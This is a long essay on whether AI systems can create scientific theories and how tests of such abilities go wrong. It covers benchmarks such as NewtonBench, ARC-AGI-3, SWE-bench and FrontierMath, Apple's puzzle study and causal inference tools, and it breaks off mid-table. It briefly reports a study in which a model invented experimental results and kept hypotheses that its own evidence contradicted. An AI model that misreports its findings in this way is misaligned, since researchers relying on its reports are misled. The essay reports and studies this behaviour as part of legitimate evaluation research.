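Creating a theory can involve four achievements: fitting a constant, finding a law, inventing a concept and choosing the question.

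The easiest test is fitting a constant. The examiner supplies a formula, such as F = G m₁m₂ / r², and some measurements, and the system estimates G. Physicists got their first good value of G from Henry Cavendish's 1798 measurements of the pull between lead balls. Ordinary statistics software can do this, so success is little evidence that a system can build a theory.

Finding a law is harder because the system is given the variables that matter but has to work out the formula. Suppose that in a simulated world the force between two unit masses is 8 at distance 1 and 1 at distance 4. Someone who assumed the inverse square law would expect 0.5 at distance 4. If the force falls as 1/rⁿ, then 4ⁿ = 8, so n = 1.5. The force at distance 9 should then be 8/27, or about 0.30, and a measurement there would test the law. Kepler discovered a law of this kind when he found that the square of a planet's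 orbital period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun.

Sometimes no formula using the given variables works, and the system has to invent a new one. Heating ice at 0°C melts it without making it warmer. Melting one gram takes about 334 joules, enough to warm a gram of water by 80 degrees, so temperature alone does not show how much heat the water has absorbed. Joseph Black introduced the concept of latent heat in the 1760s to account for this. To test for this ability, an examiner can give a system two objects that match on every listed variable but behave differently in the same experiment. If each object behaves the same way every time, the difference is not noise. The system should then propose a hidden property and use it to predict new experiments.

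Choosing a question is the hardest part to test, because there is no answer key. An examiner could give the system a domain and a budget for experiments but no problem to solve. Experts could then judge the question it chooses alongside questions from people, without knowing which came from the machine. The Wright brothers chose good questions when they replaced the general question of whether people could fly with separate problems of lift, propulsion and steering.

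This order of difficulty is only rough, since a complicated law can be harder to find than a simple hidden property.

### Theories held against the evidence

The Wright brothers are also the main example in *Theory Is All You Need* (Felin and Holweg, 2024), which argues that AI cannot create theories because a system trained to predict from data will draw whatever conclusions the existing data support. A new theory often conflicts with those data. People can believe it anyway, work out what would have to be true for it to succeed, and run experiments that produce the missing evidence. Felin and Holweg call this mismatch between belief and evidence "data-belief asymmetry".

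In the late nineteenth century, the evidence seemed to weigh against powered flight. The scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. Lord Kelvin agreed. The aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896, and Samuel Langley's attempt failed publicly nine weeks before the Wrights succeeded in 1903. That year the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one to ten million years.

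Wilbur Wright joked in a letter that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". He and his brother studied how birds position their wings when they turn, whereas LeConte had looked only at how much birds weigh. They also examined why earlier attempts had failed. They built a wind tunnel, measured the lift from wings of different shapes and found that some of Lilienthal's figures were too high. Felin and Holweg conclude that AI cannot currently imitate this combination of contrary belief, causal reasoning and experiment.

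The example supports only a weaker conclusion. Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a case where the unpopular belief proved right, and that such beliefs are hard to tell from delusions in advance. Many inventors have ignored the evidence and failed, so a willingness to ignore evidence cannot be the ability that matters.

The Wrights also had more evidence on their side than the story suggests. LeConte's birds were weak evidence about machines with engines, and Lilienthal had made many successful glides before the one that killed him. The brothers didn't need to be confident of success either. An experiment that costs $1,000 and has a 5 per cent chance of leading to an invention worth $100,000 has an expected return of $5,000, so someone whose beliefs match the evidence perfectly could still decide to run it.

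A direct test of Felin and Holweg's claim would be to train a language model only on text from before a known discovery. For flight, the text would stop before December 1903. If asked whether flight was possible, the model would presumably repeat the experts' doubts, but so would most educated people of the time. A better test would be to ask it to propose the cheapest experiments that could show the experts were wrong. The examiner would have to remove later editions and misdated documents from the training text, and avoid hinting at the answer in the question. Failure would be hard to interpret, because much less text survives from before 1903, so the model would be weaker in every subject.

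### Programs that design experiments

Felin and Holweg's argument is strongest against a program that can only predict from a fixed collection of text. It is weaker against programs that choose their own experiments, because they can produce new data. The agents that Lampinen and colleagues trained learned by imitation to choose experiments. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe other agents that explore because they receive an internal reward for actions whose results they predict badly. These agents learned to play many computer games without using the games' own scores.

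The physicist Mario Krenn also develops programs that design physics experiments. The programs have found arrangements of equipment that no physicist had managed to find, and laboratories have since carried out many of the designs. In 2017, for example, they found a new way to entangle photons. These results show that a machine can do more than reproduce what people already know.

However, the physicists chose the goal and decided which equipment the programs could combine. They usually needed weeks to understand why a design worked. Krenn's group later built a program called Theseus, which represents optical experiments as graphs and removes every unnecessary part. This helped the physicists recognise the principle behind one design and apply it to more complex kinds of entanglement. The programs' achievement is therefore closest to finding a law over given variables.

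### Altered laws of physics

Testing whether a language model can find a law requires laws that the model cannot have read about. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) has 324 tasks based on altered versions of known laws from 12 areas of physics. In a gravity task, for example, the model might choose two masses and a distance, receive the resulting force, and repeat this several times before proposing a formula. In harder tasks the law is part of a larger system, so the model has to infer it indirectly.

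NewtonBench tests finding a law largely separately from the other achievements. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that the model already knows which variables are relevant, so it does not have to invent any. The main score depends only on whether the formula has the right form, not on the exact values of its constants.

Zheng and colleagues found that leading models had a clear but fragile ability to discover laws. Their performance fell steeply as the systems being studied became more complex, and even a little measurement noise greatly reduced it. Letting the stronger models run code sometimes made them worse, because they stopped exploring too early and settled for an inadequate formula.

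In the more recent *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), Yu, Feng and colleagues tested three small or fast models, none of them a developer's flagship, in a simple loop of reasoning and experiment. The table gives the percentage of laws each model found.

| Model | Easy law, measured directly | Hard law, complex system | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
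| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.1 | 3.7 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.7 | 7.4 | 37.7 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 94.4 | 12.5 | 66.5 |

Even these lighter models can find simple laws that appear in no textbook, so they are doing more than recalling physics. Most adults would also fail to find a complicated law inside a complicated system, so the low scores in the middle column do not establish a savant-like deficit.

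Yu and colleagues examined the mistakes in 243 attempts by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In about 25 per cent of attempts, the model made claims that its own measurements did not support, for instance by misreading or inventing a result. In about 16 per cent, it identified a conflict between the evidence and its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. The model often departed from the data, whereas Felin and Holweg expected machines to follow data too closely. When Yu and colleagues added software that recorded each hypothesis and the evidence for and against it, the second kind of failure fell to 9.5 per cent.

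### Worlds with hidden properties

The benchmark *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a system can invent a variable. The system places particles in a simulated world, observes how they move and tries to work out the laws of motion before it runs out of experiments. It can ask the benchmark's software to fit the constants in any law it proposes. *EvoSCM* (2026) explains that some of these worlds contain invisible sources of force, or types of particle that look the same but behave differently. In such a world, no formula based only on visible positions and velocities will predict every particle's path.

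At the end, the system must submit a program that predicts new paths and a short explanation in words. It passes only if both are good enough, so it cannot pass just by fitting curves to the data or telling a plausible story.

In Yu and colleagues' tests with the simple loop, Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in about 18 per cent of worlds when it had three attempts at each, and the other two models succeeded in none. The added software raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's figure to about 36 per cent and the other two models' to about 9 per cent. These figures combine all the worlds, so they do not measure how often a model succeeded by proposing a hidden property.

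The software also cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's average prediction error to a tenth of its previous value, but the model's explanation score fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51. Similarly, the orbit network could predict planets' positions without having found Newton's law.

Researchers can also score a system's predictions for experiments it has never run, as *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) does. This would help an examiner identify a useful hidden variable even when the system doesn't use the name or formula a physicist would, which it shouldn't be required to do.

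### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar computer games that tests whether a player can work out how a small world operates, with a human baseline for comparison. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, each game uses a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but receives no instructions, not even on how to win. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

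The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols. They rely on basic ideas the designers expect everyone to have, for example that objects persist, that things can fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs to complete a level:

level score = (h / a)²

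Here h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the player took. If people need 10 actions, a player who takes 20 scores 25 per cent and one who takes 100 scores 1 per cent. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that thinking time is not penalised. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth one-fifteenth of the total.

Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished. The claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that some people solved each one. A typical adult would probably fail to finish quite a few. The baseline for each level comes from the people who completed it, so it is a stricter standard than the average adult's performance.

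When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. A player who completed only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as the human baseline, would have scored about 6.7 per cent. At that point the benchmark was good evidence of a savant-like deficit, because models that could write complex software did far worse than members of the public at simple games.

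By September the evidence had changed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In those notes, Astra invented a shorthand for the objects in each game, their positions and the rules that connected them. It had therefore worked out for itself what to track, which goes beyond finding a formula that relates variables someone else has listed.

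Astra did even better with the Provider Adapter, a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long histories so the model can keep using them.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

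These scores suggest that most of Astra's errors under the Standard harness came from losing track of its earlier work. If it had been unable to work out the rules, preserving its reasoning would not have raised its score to almost 100 per cent. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

Progress since OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol should be measured on the Standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8 per cent and the newer model scored 62.7 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news coverage widely compared Sol's 7.8 per cent with the newer model's 99.9 per cent, which came from a different harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that retained reasoning and compressed histories helped Sol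 too.

Astra's success is the best evidence so far that a leading model can build small theories of unfamiliar worlds at least as well as an ordinary adult. However, a developer could train a model on many similar games, and outsiders cannot easily rule this out. The ARC Prize Foundation suspected something similar with its earlier puzzles, when a Gemini model used the benchmark's colour code although nobody had mentioned it. The private versions of the new games differ from the public ones, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

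The games are also much simpler than a scientific domain. ARC Prize notes that their rules are fixed and their goals closed, and does not claim that Astra is AGI. A player has to invent a description of each world, but the designers built these worlds from familiar ideas such as objects and gravity. Black, by contrast, had to form the concept of latent heat, which nobody had done before.

### Results in mathematics and biology

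In real research, nobody knows the answer beforehand, so success is more impressive but harder to check. Results are easiest to check in mathematics. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company's claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, was based on the same model's work.

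TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the collection includes a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, both well-known subjects of research. Many of the papers come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

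A Lean proof is strong evidence that a theorem follows from its stated assumptions, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Proving a conjecture that mathematicians have already stated is closest to finding a law over given variables, because they have supplied both the concepts and the question. Some proofs do require a new concept. An examiner could check whether other mathematicians go on to use definitions from the manuscripts for different problems, which would be much better evidence of theory-building than the number of manuscripts.

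A disputed case in biology shows why it matters who supplied the concepts. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Recognising an unknown system without this help would have come close to inventing a concept, but if the group had already told Claude what to look for, Claude may only have worked out details. The full record of what the group told Claude, and when, would do more to settle the dispute than further tests of the enzymes.

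### Choosing what to investigate

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested models on work that leaves them more of the decisions. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

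People had chosen the main questions, but the agents had to decide which experiments to run next and what the results meant. Yu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that agents may stick to their first hypothesis when the evidence suggests alternatives, and they saw the same behavior in their own tests.

Two failures are too few to estimate how often such agents would succeed. Even an agent that succeeded 80 per cent of the time would fail twice in a row 4 per cent of the time. The original authors may also have preferred work that resembled their own. Hardly any ordinary adults could have done this research, so the failures show that the agents fell short of professional researchers, a much higher standard than the savant label requires.

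*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses a simpler setting that would be easier to try on ordinary adults: a room with three movable balls and a grey tile. Each of 14 basic scenes changes one physical law, and the explorer has to discover what is unusual. The explorer must choose what to investigate, because the difference might involve gravity, friction, collisions or something else. In a control scene, everything follows normal physics and the tile does nothing, so an explorer who finds a strange effect there must have imagined it.

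Noticing that a ball falls strangely is still much easier than recognising an important scientific question. Krenn and Champion describe SciMuse, a project in which more than 100 research group leaders rated how interesting they found over 4,000 AI-generated ideas. Even with these ratings, Krenn and Champion cannot yet explain what makes an idea interesting. Until someone can, examiners will have to judge a system's questions by experts' opinions and by whether the answers later prove useful.

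## Telling a missing ability from a faulty test

A low score on a causal or theory-building test may reflect a fault in the test. Linguists distinguish what a speaker knows about a language (competence) from what the speaker manages to say on a given occasion (performance). Someone who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar, and a model may likewise have an ability but fail to show it. Examiners can also make the reverse error and credit a model with an ability when it has only memorised the answers, so an ability profile can include both weaknesses and strengths that the model doesn't have.

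### How tests go wrong

A model that reaches its text limit before finishing a problem gets the same mark as one that could not solve it. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI made the limit ten times larger in November 2025 because models were increasingly exceeding it. Connection failures can have the same effect. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, network errors and timeouts interrupted 8 of the 48 problems, and it generally marked such problems as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2 per cent. If it had also solved all eight interrupted problems, it would have scored 19 per cent.

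The word fragments that models receive, called tokens, can also hide information that a person would see. The word "strawberry" may reach a model as two or three tokens instead of ten letters, so a wrong count of its r's may reflect poor knowledge of spelling rather than an inability to count, as it does if the model counts correctly when the letters are separated by spaces. The harness also affects scores. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed greatly between two harnesses.

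### What the audits of 2026 found

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which a model repairs existing software and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138.

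In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One test checked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the problem description. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. For example, the tests for one mathematics program covered three faults, only one of which had been described. Another 5.1 per cent of the problems had other defects.

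The faulty problems number about 82, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. A programmer who failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 84 per cent, and the best model had already reached 80.9. Its remaining failures were therefore poor evidence of any weakness in programming. The 59.4 per cent figure does not apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to check problems that models tended to fail.

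The same benchmark also overstated what models could do. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task description didn't mention, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which later version of the software had introduced it. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, reproduced details of the description and the official fix.

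OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have instructions that point towards the wrong behaviour. Others have tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair can pass. Reviewers chose this fault more often than any other for 9.4 per cent of the tasks.

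FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark, had errors in its problems and its grading. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42 per cent of the original 350. Earlier, a faulty grading program had rejected correct answers from five versions of OpenAI's models to one Tier 4 problem.

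*FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the digital agency Digital Applied, claims that the corrections raised all the models' scores and left their rankings largely unchanged. If so, the faulty items had little effect on comparisons between models, but such items can still make models look weaker than they are when compared with people.

Epoch AI can also check for leaked answers, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to only some of the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the rest. In Tier 4 the figures were 25 and 55 per cent, the opposite of what we would expect if the model had memorised solutions. Epoch AI considers neither difference statistically significant.

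### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported what looked like a basic limit on reasoning models. They tested models on four kinds of puzzle that can be made harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

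In another puzzle, River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that did not reason at length. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on harder ones. On the hardest, the accuracy of both fell to about zero. The reasoning models' accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight discs. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a similar limit for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1.

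The reasoning models also wrote less intermediate work as the puzzle neared the difficulty at which their accuracy collapsed, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them a complete algorithm for the puzzle hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

### What accumulated slips explain

The Tower of Hanoi has a simple solution. To move n discs, a solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. The number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives 2ⁿ − 1.

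Suppose a solver knows this rule but occasionally slips, and one wrong move spoils the attempt. If it makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the puzzle with probability p^(2ⁿ − 1).

| Discs | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% | Success at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
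| 15 | 32,767 | About 0 | About 0 | 4% |

At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the solver finishes ten discs about 36 per cent of the time and fifteen almost never. It knows the same rule in both cases. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns the calculation round to find H, the number of moves a solver can complete with success rate s:

H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of one half, H is about 693 moves if accuracy per move is 99.9 per cent, and about 6,931 if it is 99.99 per cent. A small gain in accuracy per move can therefore look like a large gain in ability.

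Small execution errors add up, which explains how the Apple scores could fall so suddenly without any change in the models' knowledge. It also explains why giving the models the algorithm didn't help, since they would gain little from reading a rule they already had.

However, a constant error rate does not fit the results. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. A solver that errs once in 45 moves would solve the five-disc puzzle only about half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Its accuracy per move must have fallen as the puzzle grew. In some cases, Claude got past move 100 with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve.

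Bad luck in sampling doesn't fully explain the slips either. Models usually choose each token partly at random, but Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness turned off. It solved none of the eight-disc puzzles that way, compared with 18.2 per cent with the randomness on.

The number of moves also can't explain the differences between puzzles. Claude made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, which takes just 11 crossings with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains fewer examples of River Crossing, which would mean that success depended partly on familiarity. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that the number of available actions also affects how well sequence models can learn a puzzle.

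### The replies to Apple

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), at first blamed limits on output length. In a later correction, Lawsen conceded that most models failed well before reaching those limits. At roughly ten tokens per move, a list of 255 moves takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. Lawsen then argued that the models understood the solution, since they could write a short program for it, but chose not to list every move.

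That would explain an answer that stops early, but not a wrong move about 40 moves into the list. The program is also weaker evidence than it seems, because programming textbooks often include solutions to the Tower of Hanoi and a model may have memorised one. Shojaee and colleagues disallowed tools partly for this reason.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output explanation directly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies working together did worse. They had trouble from four discs, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

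Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' second finding weakened Apple's case more than their first. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three people, so the original study had marked models down for failing impossible puzzles. When they used only solvable versions, Gemini handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. This puzzle is long but easy, because one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time, in 197 crossings. Gemini had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

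Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the versions with six or more pairs. They reply that their models mostly failed starting at three pairs, a version that can be solved. That is a fair defence of their results for those models, but Gemini easily solved the small puzzles with a two-person boat, so not all reasoning models of the time shared the failure.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) gives the strongest evidence that a language model can apply the Hanoi rule. Its system solved a 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by requesting each move separately. It discarded suspicious-looking answers and repeated each request until one answer led the others by a set number of votes.

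Voting can remove random slips quickly. Suppose there are two candidate moves and each vote is right 99 per cent of the time. If an answer needs a lead of k votes to win, the wrong move wins with probability 1 / (1 + 99^k). Requiring a lead of three gives about a 34 per cent chance of completing all the moves without error, and a lead of four gives about 99 per cent. But voting would increase errors if the wrong move were the most common answer, so the model must usually have found the right one. However, people divided the task into single moves, so the result does not show that a model could have organised the work itself.

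Even a failure on a single move can have more than one cause. *LEAD* (2026) separates the causes by asking the model for both its next move and the resulting position. The model has lost track of the discs if it chooses the right move but records the wrong position, and it has misapplied the rule if it chooses the wrong move from a correct position.

The results suggest that the models of early 2025 could apply the rule to individual moves but not reliably over a long sequence. This is a weakness, but a smaller one than the absence of reasoning that many readers inferred from the title of Apple's paper. It may not be savant-like either, because Apple tested no people for comparison, and few adults could write out 255 moves without a mistake.

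### What a bizarre error proves

Some mistakes seem too strange to blame on a faulty test. Researchers can make an image classifier, a network that labels pictures, give a photograph a completely different label by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Critics have taken these "adversarial" images as proof that such networks never learned the concepts behind the labels. Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors compared the networks to a Potemkin village, a false front that looks convincing only from the usual angle.

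Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a mistake no person would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, reveals only a blind spot when considered on its own. Such a mistake might show that a system was far below us if intelligence lay on a single scale, but they reject that idea. People have blind spots too. We fall for optical illusions that might look ridiculous to a being immune to them, and nobody concludes from this that we lack general intelligence.

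They support this with *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who altered images so that a network would mistake, say, a dog for a cat, and labelled them with the mistaken answer. The labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained only on these images classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs much better than chance. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that really distinguish cats from dogs, although people cannot see them.

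A critic could accept all this and reply that a systematic error still shows which rule a system is using. Suppose a pupil answers 26 to 52 − 38 and 34 to 71 − 45. The pupil is taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and will probably answer 34 to 83 − 57. This method gives the right answer to 58 − 32, so a test without borrowing would miss the error. Similarly, a skin-cancer classifier that keeps reacting to rulers in photographs is using the rulers to make its classifications.

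Ilyas and colleagues' experiment supports this critic as much as it supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel, because it shows that the network's errors follow a rule and that the rule differs from ours. Psychologists similarly use optical illusions to discover the assumptions behind human vision. So a bizarre error is weak evidence about general intelligence, but a pattern of such errors can be good evidence about one ability. An examiner should therefore try to reproduce a strange failure with new items and see whether a proposed rule predicts the next mistake.

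### A checking procedure

An examiner who finds an apparent deficit can make four changes to the test, one at a time.

| Change | If the score rises | If the score does not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the items, rename the objects and space out the letters | The original presentation hid the ability | Presentation is probably not the cause |
| Allow tools, such as running code | The system can find a method but cannot reliably carry it out alone | It may lack a method, or be unable to turn it into code |
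| Raise the budget for text, time and attempts | A limit was cutting its work short, or its successes are rare | More room alone does not help |
| Train it briefly on similar items | It had most of what it needed, or learns the task quickly | The gap is probably deeper than unfamiliarity with the format |

If a system scores lower when the questions are reworded, it had probably memorised some of the original answers. A system that is allowed tools might also run a memorised program, so the examiner can change the puzzle itself. For example, if discs in the Tower of Hanoi may move only between neighbouring pegs, moving n discs from one end peg to the other takes 3ⁿ − 1 moves, and the usual program no longer works.

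When raising the budget, the examiner should check whether the system had used up the old one. Apple's models mostly had not. Extra attempts also raise the chance of a lucky guess, so the items need answers that are hard to guess. After brief training, the examiner should test the system with new wording and new structures, because the gains may be as narrow as those on Corr2Cause.

Finally, ordinary adults should take the same items. If most of them also fail, even a very low score from the system is not evidence of a savant-like deficit. If most adults succeed on sound items and the system still fails after all four changes, a missing ability is the most likely explanation. If the system fails only without tools, the examiner should record a weakness in carrying out steps unaided and report its score with tools alongside.

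## Mending the deficits with further computation

If a system still fails well-designed tests after these changes, a developer can try to supply the missing ability by attaching a program that does what the language model cannot. The developer can also keep the same kind of model and use more computation to train it or to produce each answer.

### Adding a causal engine

A causal engine takes over the formal part of causal reasoning. The language model reads a question and draws a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An identification algorithm then checks whether the observed data determine the effect of an intervention, given that graph. If they do, the algorithm returns a formula for the effect, and if not, it reports that none exists.

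In a textbook example, some hidden trait makes people more likely both to smoke and to fall ill. Nobody has measured the trait, so researchers cannot adjust for it as they could for the size of kidney stones. But suppose that smoking causes the disease only by leaving tar in the lungs, and that the trait affects tar only through smoking. The algorithm then returns this formula, where m is the presence or absence of tar:

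P(disease | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) × Σ_x′ P(disease | x′, m) × P(x′)

In an invented population, half the people smoke, and 90 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers have tar in their lungs. The disease rates are:

| | No tar | Tar |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 10% | 20% |
| Smokers | 50% | 60% |

Of the smokers, 59 per cent are ill, compared with 11 per cent of non-smokers, a gap of 48 points. But tar raises the risk of illness by only 10 points in either group, and smoking raises the chance of tar by 80 points, so smoking itself adds 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. The formula gives the same difference, since it predicts that 39 per cent would fall ill if everyone smoked and 31 per cent if nobody did.

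Whether the algorithm succeeds depends on the graph. If the model leaves out tar and draws an arrow straight from smoking to disease, the algorithm reports failure. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) gives a version that also returns the reason for the failure, a pattern in the graph called a hedge. If a graph contains a hedge, two causal models can share that graph and produce the same observations but give different results for the intervention, so no formula based on those observations could be right for both.

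If the model instead leaves out the hidden trait, the algorithm returns the whole 48-point gap as the effect of smoking. A check against the data could catch this mistake, because the graph now implies that among people with tar, smokers and non-smokers fall ill equally often, but the table shows 60 and 20 per cent. If the model also draws a direct arrow from smoking to disease, the algorithm still returns 48 points, but the graph is compatible with any data, so such a check cannot reveal the error.

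For the standard problem, the algorithm finds a formula whenever one exists, as *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (2026) confirms, but the rules behind it miss some answers to a broader problem. *CausalSmith* (2026) describes a formal library that includes a proof that the algorithm's formulas are correct. The calculation takes little compute, and *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* (2018) describes ordinary statistical software that does it.

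Drawing the graph is much less reliable. According to *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026), language models judge what causes what from knowledge gained in training, not by inference from data, and the standard test graphs may have been in their training text. Even a small error rate also makes a fully correct graph unlikely. A graph of 20 variables has 190 pairs, so a model that judged each pair correctly 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole graph right about 0.3 per cent of the time. Many of the errors would not affect a given question, but *CauTion* (2026) finds that several methods combining a language model with a statistical algorithm allow the model's errors to reach any arrow in the final graph unchecked. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025)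 concludes that language models should only assist in finding causes.

Drawing a graph first can still help. In *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025), a model built a graph before answering each question in Corr2Cause, the test of deducing causes from correlations. Its scores rose substantially and stayed high when the variable names changed, whereas specially trained models had failed under that change.

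Real studies are harder. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 on 174 causal questions with data, mostly from published political science. The model chose the right general strategy 81 per cent of the time but got every detail of the research design right only 38 per cent. Its most common mistake was omitting variables it should have adjusted for.

The lower figure probably exaggerates the deficit. In 28 cases the model gave the effect a different technical name from the one in the answer key. In another 24, it mistook a study of home visits to infants for a randomised trial. The original study was one, but statisticians often use a version with some of the treated families removed, so the model may have remembered the original. Its numerical estimates fell within the reference study's margin of error 83 per cent of the time.

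A correct design does not guarantee a correct calculation either. Of the 426 analyses in *CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) whose code ran without error, 15.5 per cent still failed to produce the right estimate, even though answers up to 50 per cent off counted as correct. In an earlier trial, models from two companies both returned 5.075 when the answer was 1.428. When Zhang and colleagues gave nine models the correct design to use instead of their own, with instructions for carrying it out, the success rate rose from 15.0 to 51.5 per cent. A causal engine would therefore need tested statistical code as well as an identification algorithm.

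### Choosing experiments

When no formula exists, or nobody trusts the graph, the system needs new data. If two variables X and Y are correlated, X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or something else may cause both. Setting each variable in turn and checking whether the other changes distinguishes these three cases.

| True cause | After setting X | After setting Y |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | Y changes | X does not change |
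| Y causes X | Y does not change | X changes |
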